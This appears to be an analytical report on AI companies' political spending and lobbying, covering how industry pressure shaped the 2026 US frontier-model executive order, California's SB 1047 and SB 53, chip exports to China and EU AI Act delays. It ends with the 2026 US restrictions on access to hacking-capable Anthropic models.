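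Meta set up its own committees for state elections, which give it a way to influence the state laws that its rivals want Congress to override. In 2025 it announced a committee for California and a national one called the American Technology Excellence Project. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races that year.

These groups' advertisements often barely mention AI. An arm of Leading the Future spent about $372,000 promoting Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior" who "knows how to win a fight", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Gober won the nomination. With advertisements like these, a group can help a friendly candidate without asking voters to agree with it about AI.

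Some of the industry's political spending is hard to trace. The super PAC Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept.

### The November 2026 midterms

Totals for AI money in the midterms depend on what they include. Campaign Legal Center counted over $180 million in donations from AI companies and a few rich individuals to industry-affiliated groups by September. Stan put direct spending on House and Senate races at $79 million across 68 seats. The figures differ partly because the groups kept some of their money and spent some on state races and running costs.

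More of the direct spending by AI-focused super PACs favoured regulation than opposed it. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counted $72.3 million by 6 November, with $44.4 million from groups worried about AI's dangers or its effects on ordinary people and $27.9 million from pro-industry groups. These figures contradict Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, who told POGO that "all of the money" was against regulation. His complaint fits the lobbying totals better, though even there Anthropic's lobbyists are an exception.

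The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan. Bores lost, and the industry's money may have contributed, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

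Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, also lost, despite $4.8 million in spending by Leading the Future's affiliates, the group's largest on a competitive race in November. Her Democratic opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Across the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI camp lost. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI groups had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Crypto groups provided much of the money behind that side, so the result only partly reflects how voters judged AI.

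Some groups on the other side did very well. Tomorrow Together, which supports regulation of AI and data centres, won all six races it entered, according to *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). But Democrats won control of Congress that night, and AI-sceptic groups had mostly attacked Republicans, so these groups would have won many races anyway. In a poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more cited corruption or the cost of living. Many of those who cared about AI were probably thinking about electricity bills or a nearby data centre rather than models that can hack.

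### Why spending does not measure influence

A political group can improve its win rate by backing candidates who are already certain to win. The main crypto network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). AI groups used a similar strategy. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to The Intercept's analysis. Winners might still be grateful for the money, even if it didn't affect the result.

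Campaign spending may also make politicians who are never targeted more cautious. A legislator who saw millions of dollars spent against Bores might decide not to write an AI bill. Nobody would record that decision, so counting wins and losses would miss it. The fear should weaken when targets win, and some politicians have used the spending to their advantage. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, attacked AI money in his campaign and won, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

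Companies can also spend heavily on lobbying because they are in a weak position. Anthropic and OpenAI both spent record amounts in the second quarter of 2026, when the government restricted Anthropic's models and delayed one of OpenAI's. They probably increased their spending in response to these setbacks.

The best general evidence comes from other industries. Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 policy issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found little connection between each side's resources and the outcome. The side defending existing policy usually won, because it is hard to get Congress to act. If this holds for AI, companies that oppose a binding federal safety law start with an advantage that spending totals don't show. But companies that want Congress to override state laws need a new law, as Anthropic does, so they would share its disadvantage.

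### What each part of the industry wants

Companies put many of their positions in writing in March 2025, when the White House consulted on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI proposed that companies work voluntarily with the federal government and get relief from state laws in return. Google also wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic put more emphasis on government testing for security risks and on stronger export controls. The table combines these submissions with later statements and political spending.

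| Company or group | Review before release | State AI laws | Chip exports | How this fits its business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Voluntary federal testing | A federal law should override them | Keep chips from China, sell more AI to allies | One set of rules is cheaper, and voluntary tests rarely delay a product |
| Anthropic | Wants Congress to require safeguards | Keep them unless federal safeguards are adequate | Stricter limits on China | Sells to businesses that want reliable AI; Chinese rivals with fewer chips are weaker |
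| Google and Microsoft | Both agreed to voluntary CAISI testing | Favour federal rules | Fewer limits on friendly countries | Both sell cloud computing around the world |
| Meta | Not among the five developers with CAISI agreements in May 2026 | Opposes many of them and funds friendly state candidates | Lobbies on exports, but filings don't give its position | Runs consumer services in every state and has released open-weight models |
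| Nvidia | No prominent demand | Wants one federal standard | Fewer limits, including on sales to China | Sells chips, and China is a huge market |
| Andreessen Horowitz (investor) | Regulate harmful uses, not the building of models | A federal law should override them | Not a central aim of Leading the Future | Owns parts of many start-ups that can't afford large legal teams |
| Open-weight developers | Many fear approval rules that they could not meet | Many oppose liability for what later users do | No shared position | They can't monitor or recall a model after release |

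Chip exports divide the industry most clearly. The GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill, would have required chip makers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia opposed it, while Microsoft and Amazon, which buy large numbers of those chips, supported it.

Almost every position in the table fits the commercial interest of whoever holds it, so that fit is a poor way to tell who is sincere. Nvidia's managers may honestly believe that selling chips to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and Anthropic's may honestly believe that such sales are dangerous. A position is better evidence of sincerity when it goes against the company's interest. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Two months later Amodei publicly compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, which he would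 have avoided if the company cared only about its investors.

### Research on regulatory capture

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande published an early study of the subject, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, in 2024. They interviewed 17 AI policy experts about which outcomes would count as regulatory capture in the United States and how companies might bring them about. The experts most often mentioned these channels:

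- agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions the government discusses (15 of the 17 interviews)
- advocacy, including lobbying (13)
- influence over academic research (10)
- control of information (9)
- the industry's prestige among officials (7)
- influence over the media (7)

The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that overemphasise some goals at the expense of others. The study shows what well-informed people suspected. It also helps explain why spending figures leave out so much of the industry's influence, since agenda-setting doesn't need a large budget. But 17 interviews cannot show how often these methods work, and the study predates the super PACs and the government's restrictions on Mythos.

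Other researchers compare what companies ask for with what governments adopt. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, studied about 1,700 comments on more than 30 US rules from 1994 to 2001. Agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction business commenters wanted, and did not appear to do so for other groups. The study did not cover AI, but its method is stronger than interviewing people because it involves tracking how each proposal changed. It can't rule out that businesses had better arguments.

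*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examined the evidence cited in public comments on US AI rules and found that industry commenters cited less of every type. This casts some doubt on the claim that agencies regulating AI need consultations to obtain industry's expertise. Companies may instead offer their best evidence in private meetings, where rivals and critics can't check it. They may also rely on knowledge of their own systems, for which there is nothing to cite.

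Similar wording in a company's proposals and a government's policy is weak evidence that the company influenced the policy. When the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, Anthropic said that many of the recommendations reflected the company's own submission. The plan also discouraged states from adopting burdensome AI rules, as OpenAI and others had wanted. Several rivals could therefore claim success from the same document, and officials may already have favoured some of the ideas. A researcher would need drafts from before and after the companies intervened to know what difference they made.

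Companies can also influence the rules through their safety practices. Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that model evaluations and other safety methods can steer regulators towards voluntary standards that industry controls. The US scheme partly fits this description, since testing is voluntary but the NSA chooses its own tests.

### Do companies play the danger down or exaggerate it?

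Critics accuse AI companies of two opposite kinds of dishonesty. The older accusation is that they play down risks to avoid regulation, as tobacco companies did. On this view, Leading the Future's talk of innovation and competition with China is meant to protect profits, and calls for more evidence are meant to delay regulation.

The other accusation is that warnings are marketing. Calling a model too dangerous to release implies that it is very good, which can attract customers and investors. Warnings can also lead to rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". James Lewis, a former diplomat, told the New York Post, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors."

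Anthropic replied that it had supported California's SB 53, which exempts developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less from its main duties. A company that wanted to harm start-ups would be unlikely to support that exemption. The reply is less convincing when it comes to large rivals, because a company that already runs expensive safety tests loses little when the law makes everyone run them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator but says that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades. The paper is more concerned that other groups, such as lawyers and media companies, might use a regulator to protect themselves from AI.

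One company can face both accusations. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told senators that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring developers to get government approval before release would be "disastrous". By 2025 OpenAI faced much stronger competition, and Washington had become hostile to regulation. Altman may have had good reasons to change his mind, but his new position also suited OpenAI.

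The companies have a good defence against both accusations, because officials need what they know, as the warning about Mythos showed. A government that treated all contact with industry as corruption would be slower to notice the next dangerous ability. This defence justifies sharing facts about a model, but not letting the same company decide what the government should do about them. Officials may find it hard to accept the facts without also accepting the company's recommendations when a single briefing contains both.

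Independent tests are the most direct check on whether a company's warnings are honest or marketing. UK AISI's results showed that Anthropic had not invented the danger from Mythos Preview, though Stanislav Fort's work with smaller models suggests the company may have made it seem more exceptional than it was. OpenAI's 2019 warnings about GPT-2 held up less well.

Anthropic gave up revenue by keeping Mythos off general sale for four months, which suggests that its warnings were not just advertising, though the publicity may have helped to sell its other models. A company that used fear only to sell its products would warn less once fear led to restrictions like the June shutdown of Mythos, while one that believed its warnings would have reason to continue.

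The wording a company proposes for a law is another clue to its motives. If it wants to shut out rivals, it should favour fixed costs that fall hardest on small developers, or tests that only its own kind of model can pass. If it wants to avoid regulation altogether, it should oppose even light duties such as reporting a serious accident. An honest company should support rules that restrict its own products at least as much as its rivals'. Anthropic's record here is mixed, since it supported SB 53 but later weakened its own promise to pause development.

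Private documents would be the strongest evidence. In the 1990s, lawsuits forced American tobacco companies to release internal papers showing that they had privately acknowledged dangers they denied in public. For an AI company, the equivalent might be a staff message saying that a public warning was exaggerated, or a test result that managers left out of a briefing to officials. Outsiders currently have little chance of finding either.

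## How much has lobbying changed particular controls?

Lobbying has more often changed the timing and terms of AI controls than stopped them. In 2026 it helped delay a US order on frontier models by 12 days and cut the longest review period from 90 days to 30. In California, companies got a safety bill softened, but the governor vetoed it anyway, and a milder law followed a year later. The US loosened limits on chip sales to China after Nvidia's chief executive appealed to President Trump in person. European companies got most of the delay they wanted, but their lobbying may not have been the reason.

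The evidence that lobbying caused a change is strongest when a company made a specific request, the text then changed to match, and someone who took part in the decision attributes the change to the request.

### The cancelled signing of 21 May 2026

The White House's first public idea was tougher than anything it later put in writing. On 6 May its economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, described a process that would release models only once they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", referring to the US agency that approves medicines (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). That evening the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wrote that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" (Bloomberg, *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won't Pick Winners in AI Race*, 2026). Hassett soon denied that anybody wanted a "giant new bureaucracy"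 (Axios, *AI executive action stalled by infighting*, 2026).

By 19 May officials were briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Reflection AI on a voluntary scheme, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). Developers could give the government access to their most capable models up to 90 days before releasing them to other partners. Technology companies wanted 14 days, according to press reports summarised in Pigman's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026).

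The White House invited company leaders to a signing ceremony on Thursday 21 May. It cancelled the event about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way to Washington, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026).

Most accounts give the largest role to David Sacks, the investor who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in late March but still co-chaired the president's science council. According to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), Sacks attended briefings on the order that week and reportedly indicated that he would not oppose it. He then called the president and argued that the reviews would slow American companies down and might become de facto licensing, meaning that companies would need government approval in practice although no law required it. He also feared that a later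 administration could make the reviews mandatory.

Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg's role is disputed. Semafor reported that they and Sacks persuaded the White House to call off the order, with help from sympathetic officials on Hassett's staff and in the vice president's office. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reported that all three men spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk replied that the president "only spoke to me after declining to sign", and Meta said the same about Zuckerberg. The reports rely on unnamed sources and the denials come from interested parties, so neither settles the question.

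### Did the calls change the president's mind?

Trump may not have needed much persuading. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. One of Axios' sources said the president "just hates regulation".

There were other possible reasons for the cancellation:

- Several chief executives could not attend and planned to send deputies, which would have spoiled the photographs. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* attributes this explanation to Politico.
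- The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies both wanted to run the tests.
- Some people in the industry questioned why the Treasury would lead the work on software flaws when other agencies had more expertise.

Sacks's call probably decided the timing, but it worked because Trump already agreed with much of what Sacks told him. The call was new, and Trump's public explanation repeated one of its main arguments. Trump's general dislike of regulation can't fully explain the timing, because he presumably already held that view when his staff sent out the invitations on Wednesday. The disputes between agencies were also weeks old.

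OpenAI supported the order, according to Semafor, and Kahn reported that Anthropic did too, so it would be misleading to call the outcome a victory for the AI industry as a whole. Sacks was also both an AI investor and an adviser to the president.

Trump also faced pressure from the other side. That week his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives asked him to require tests of powerful models before release. A poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, found that 79% of Republican voters favoured such testing.

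### How the order came back

Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross revived the order, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling the administration that their models were becoming more powerful and that it could not keep putting off a decision. After a meeting on Monday 1 June, which Sacks joined by phone, Trump concluded that enough of the industry would accept 30 days, and he signed the order the next day.

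The leaked May draft makes it possible to check what had changed.

| Point | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before release to other partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Mandatory licensing | Expressly not authorised | Same wording |
| Who decides which models qualify | Director of the NSA | Director of the NSA |
| Commerce Department's role | Consulted through the head of NIST | Consulted through the commerce secretary and the head of NIST |

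This comparison weakens some of the claims about Sacks's influence. *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said that Sacks had secured the shorter window and a voluntary framework, and that he and Hassett's deputy, Ryan Baasch, had pushed for the wording against licensing. But the May draft was already voluntary and contained that wording, so the late intervention changed little except the length of the window. Sacks may have won the other points earlier, since officials had first considered a compulsory review.

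Opinions differ on how much the shorter review period mattered. Sacks called it a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their products, according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance who now works for a lobbying firm, called it a "minor win" for the industry and wrote in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that Sacks had won the battle over delay but "lost the war". *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, likewise concluded that the core of the scheme had "survived intact".

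The shorter window gives officials fewer models to review at once, but less time for each. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, accept that 90 days is a real burden in a fast-moving market, and cite a recent three-month period in which developers released six models. At that rate, officials using the full 90 days would have about six models under review at any time. With 30 days they would have about two, which would be easier for a small team. But OpenAI took 25 days to decide whether its own model, Astra, had reached the company's Critical level for hacking. Outsiders who knew the model less well could easily need more than 30.

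The delay was short. If Trump had signed on 21 May, the response time for Mythos would have been at least 53 days instead of 65. The earlier arguments inside the administration and a presidential trip to China in mid-May probably caused more delay than the phone calls did.

### What the signed order requires

Most of Executive Order 14409 concerns the government's own defences. It gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening military, intelligence and civilian networks, and told CISA to extend its help to hospitals, banks and utilities. The Treasury also had 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing repairs. Agencies had 60 days to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists and to design the tests and voluntary reviews of frontier models.

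The order also lets the government and a developer choose together which "trusted partners" receive a model early. Frazier and Rozenshtein worry that officials could use this to favour some companies, leaving others less time to prepare for new attacks.

The draft order required the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but it only made a request of the companies that build AI. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, found this contrast striking. The signed order kept both provisions.

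The order's denial of any licensing power reassures companies only about the order itself, because the Federal Register text expressly preserves the government's other powers. Within two weeks, the administration had cut off access to Mythos anyway.

The order came with no new money, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. In *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the think tank CSIS doubted that the order would change how developers behaved, because most of the large ones already gave CAISI early access. If so, companies fought over a scheme that added little to what they were already doing. Sacks and his allies were more worried about what the scheme might become than about its initial form.

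### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill on the most expensive AI models. It would have required developers to prevent "critical harms" such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. Developers would also have needed a way to shut a model down completely, and would have had to certify their compliance to a new state agency under penalty of perjury.

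Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators changed it. In a letter of 23 July 2024, it asked them to drop the new agency and to stop the state from penalising companies before any harm had occurred. On 15 August, a committee removed the agency and the perjury penalty and narrowed the state's power to punish developers before a disaster. Wiener, the bill's author, said in a press release that the amendments did not include everything Anthropic had asked for but addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry. This is unusually good evidence of influence, because Wiener himself connected the request to the change.

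Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz still opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models and that the bill might drive talent out of California. Musk, who ran a competing AI company, supported the bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules that took account of how people used a model.

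Newsom's signing of SB 53 exactly a year later casts doubt on that explanation. SB 53, another Wiener bill, also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its main duties on large companies. The two bills differed mainly in what they required developers to do.

| Provision | SB 1047 as introduced | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New state agency | Yes | No, but a new board within an existing agency | No |
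| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Required | Not required |
| Check on compliance | Certificate under penalty of perjury | Yearly outside audit from 2026 | Published safety framework |
| Penalties before any harm | Yes | Mainly for imminent threats | Yes, for breaking the company's own framework or the reporting rules |

Penalties fell as well. Under SB 1047 as passed, a first violation could have cost a developer up to 10% of what it spent on computing power to train the model, so $10 million if it spent $100 million. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

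Newsom may therefore have objected more to the burden on companies than he admitted in the veto message, which would fit the industry's complaints. But Nancy Pelosi and eight other California Democrats in Congress also opposed SB 1047, as did some academics, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. After the veto, Newsom asked Li and two other experts to lead a study. Their June 2025 report recommended openness, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents, and Wiener used it to write SB 53. The experts' advice explains the milder law at least as well as lobbying does.

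Companies did not get everything they wanted in SB 53 either. In August 2025 OpenAI asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had agreed to follow the EU's code of practice or had a testing agreement with the federal government. The final law has a much narrower provision that lets the state accept an equivalent federal system for reporting incidents. An earlier version would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it.

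SB 53 was still a gain for governments trying to notice new dangers. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens lives. They must also send that office summaries of how they assessed catastrophic risk from internal use. The fight over SB 1047 delayed such duties by about a year and removed the shutdown requirement and the audits.

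### Selling advanced chips to China

Export controls on chips slow foreign developers down, which gives the US government more time to prepare after an American model gains a dangerous ability. In October 2022 BIS, the Commerce Department's export control office, stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China without a licence. Nvidia responded by designing slightly weaker chips that fell below the limits. BIS tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, that the new rules allowed. At this stage the government was winning most of the arguments over the controls.

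In January 2025, during President Biden's last week in office, BIS issued a much wider rule on where American AI technology could go. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains how it worked:

- Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely.
- Most other countries faced a cap, which they could raise by meeting security standards or reaching an agreement with Washington.
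- China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could not buy advanced chips at all.

The rule was also the first to control exports of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, though it exempted published weights. It would have limited who could receive a powerful closed model as well as who could build one.

Nvidia immediately criticised the rule, and seven Republican senators asked the new administration to withdraw it, arguing that it would push countries towards cheap Chinese technology. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would scrap the rule, calling it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". Its main requirements never took effect. Nvidia wanted this outcome, but so did the senators and many governments facing caps, and the administration was repealing many of Biden's policies anyway.

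Lobbying over Nvidia's H20 chip is easier to trace. In early April 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club, and NPR reported that the White House had then dropped a plan to restrict the chip. Any reprieve Huang won was brief, because within days BIS restricted the chip through an is-informed letter, which tells one company that a named product now needs an export licence. Nvidia lost $4.5 billion on unsold chips and purchase commitments.

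Huang had more success that summer. He met Trump in July, and days later Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences for the H20. In August the company agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20% and that Huang had negotiated him down. Lobbying cases rarely include an account of the bargaining from the person who made the decision.

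In December 2025 Trump went further and agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip more than six times as powerful as the H20 by the measure BIS uses, in return for a 25% share of the revenue. In January 2026 BIS issued a rule under which it would judge each licence application for such chips individually instead of presuming refusal. Exporters had to show that American customers would not face shortages, have the chips tested in the United States, and limit the total computing power of those chips sold to China to half the total sold at home. Nvidia's newer and more powerful Blackwell chips remained off limits.

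Congress did not reverse the policy. In December 2025 it left the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority, out of the annual defence bill. Nvidia and the White House had both lobbied against the act.

Trade talks are the main rival explanation. China had restricted exports of rare earth minerals, which American factories needed, and Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick both linked the H20 decision to those negotiations. Sacks also supported the sales on strategic grounds, arguing that Chinese developers who could buy American chips would be slower to switch to Huawei's. Huang made the same argument in public. Officials might have reached this position without Huang, but his meetings with Trump had some influence on the details of the H20 deal.

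Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20, so the concession was worth less to Nvidia than it seemed. This also weakens the claim that China urgently needed the chip.

### Europe's postponed duties

The EU AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that selects job applicants, decides who gets credit or helps run a power grid. Suppliers must manage risks, keep records and make sure people can oversee the system. Most of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, were due to begin a year later.

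In July 2025 the leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission to pause the AI Act's high-risk duties and its duties on general-purpose models for two years. The Commission publicly refused the next day. But on 19 November it proposed postponing the high-risk duties until technical standards were ready, with final deadlines of December 2027 and August 2028.

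The law that followed made those deadlines the starting dates. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have begun, according to that month's *National Law Review* article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Companies therefore got a delay of 16 months for most high-risk uses and 12 months for regulated products, instead of the 24 months they had asked for.

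The Commission refused a delay and then proposed one four and a half months later, which looks bad. But it might well have had to postpone the duties even if no company had complained, because the standards that companies needed in order to comply were badly late. Some member states had also not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the law. Sweden's prime minister had called for a pause before the companies' letter, and Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who had written an influential report on Europe's economy, called for one in September. The US government was also pressing Europe to loosen its digital rules.

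The duties on general-purpose models had begun in August 2025, and the companies failed to get them paused, so the postponement had little effect on how soon European officials would hear about a model like Mythos. It mattered more to people whom employers or banks might use software to judge. The same law added a ban on apps that make fake nude images, so it was not purely a concession to industry.

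### Overriding state laws

OpenAI, Google and others wanted federal law to override state AI laws, which is called preemption, but Congress refused. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year block on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a second attempt to pass a block failed in December.

Trump then signed an order on 11 December 2025 that went as far as he could without Congress, though it did not override any state law. As the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explained, the order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones within 90 days. It also told agencies to use federal funding to pressure states, and White House officials to draft a bill for Congress that would leave certain state rules in place, including those on child safety.

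The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected much of the order to face legal problems in court. For example, the order relied partly on the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies and may have no authority over AI. The firm thought the order might still make states more cautious about enforcing their laws.

A leaked draft of the AI executive order had the blunter title "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Summary of Differences Between Draft and Final AI Executive Order*. The signed version was called "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", but the change of title is not evidence that anyone won a concession.

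The order gave the industry a weaker version of what it had failed to get from Congress. But Trump had already called for a single national standard, and Sacks, who helped to lead the effort, was then a government official. It is hard to separate the industry's influence from the views of officials Trump had appointed from the industry. The administration was also flexible with OpenAI, which was on good terms with the White House. Semafor reported in May 2026 that the administration had given the company a "green light" to seek state rules it liked, despite the order.

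Anthropic wrote its own federal AI safety bill and had been circulating it confidentially in Congress when Politico published it on 16 October 2026, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, an article in The Next Web that month. Safety campaigners complained that it was weaker than the main bill Congress was already considering. Under Anthropic's bill, outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only if it convinced a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

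The court requirement would have protected Anthropic from another sudden shutdown like the one in June, so the company had an obvious interest in it. It would also protect any developer from an official acting on a whim. But a court would want strong evidence, which officials may not have when they first learn of a dangerous ability. Critics could object to the proposal only because the leak had let them see the text. The leak had not changed any law by then, but it shows that publicity can change a lobbying proposal before legislators vote on it.

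### Which cases have the best evidence?

The table ranks the cases by how well the evidence connects lobbying to the result, strongest first. A high rank does not mean the change was large.

| Rank | Case | Effect on the control | Evidence for lobbying | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SB 1047 amendments, August 2024 | Altered: no new agency, weaker penalties | The author said the changes answered Anthropic's and others' concerns | Legislators had other critics to satisfy |
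| 2 | US frontier model order, 2026 | Delayed by 12 days and altered: 90 days became 30 | Companies asked for fewer days, and officials described the calls | Trump disliked regulation |
| 3 | H20 and H200 sales to China, 2025–26 | Altered: near-ban became licensed sales | Trump described bargaining with Huang | Trade talks with China |
| 4 | SB 1047 veto, September 2024 | Stopped, with a milder law a year later | Newsom's stated reason fits poorly with his signing of SB 53 | Opposition from Democrats and academics |
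| 5 | Repeal of the wider chip rule, 2025 | Stopped before its main duties began | Nvidia campaigned against it | A new president reversing Biden's policies |
| 6 | Order against state laws, December 2025 | Put pressure on state controls without overriding them | Companies had asked for preemption | The administration already wanted it |
| 7 | EU high-risk duties, 2026 | Delayed by 12 to 16 months | Companies had asked for two years | The technical standards were late |

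The order of ranks 2 and 3 is debatable. Trump's own account of his bargain with Huang is better evidence than anonymous reports about phone calls, but it concerns the price of the licences. The trade talks are a strong alternative explanation for the decision to grant them. For the frontier model order, the leaked draft shows exactly which term changed.

Anthropic's bill is not in the table because it has not become law. If it does, comparing the law with the leaked version will show how much of the company's wording was kept.

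Industry pressure helped to stop at most two controls, and California replaced one of those within a year. The longest delay, in Europe, has the weakest link to lobbying. The evidence is best that lobbying changed the terms of controls, and the three strongest cases all depended on a few people whom a company could reach directly, either a bill's author or the president. Lobbying may have more influence in such cases, but its influence is also easier to trace, because a decision that passes through 27 governments and a parliament has many more possible causes.

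## Do demonstrated capabilities lead governments to restrict private access?

The US government acted three times in two months in 2026 to limit who could use new AI models. In late April it opposed a wider release of Claude Mythos Preview. On 12 June it cut foreigners off from two newer Anthropic models, and two weeks later it asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Hacking ability was part of the reason each time, but not enough on its own, since officials left some comparable models on sale. They stepped in when a model that was good at hacking had reached, or was about to reach, many more users and they weren't confident its developer could prevent misuse.

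### The objection of late April

The White House told Anthropic that it opposed the company's plan to expand access to Mythos Preview from about 50 organisations to about 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which drew on reports by the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg. Officials worried that the model could be misused and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve that many organisations without slowing down the government's own use of it.

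Only the first of these reasons concerns danger. Any large customer might give the second to a supplier that was short of capacity, and it suggests that officials feared the model's abilities but also wanted them for themselves.

The objection was not legally binding. Anthropic added about 150 partners on 2 June, and The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Splits Its Most Powerful Model Into Public and Restricted Tiers* put the total at roughly 200 organisations a week later. The White House therefore delayed the expansion by at most about five weeks.

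### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Both versions used the same underlying model, so only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the hacking capabilities of Mythos 5.

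At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to get a government licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a reprinted Bloomberg report. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

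The letter came three days after the launch, whereas Trump signed an order at least 65 days after officials learned about Mythos Preview. By June, officials already knew what models of this kind could do, and they had a legal tool they could use without writing a new rule or persuading other departments.

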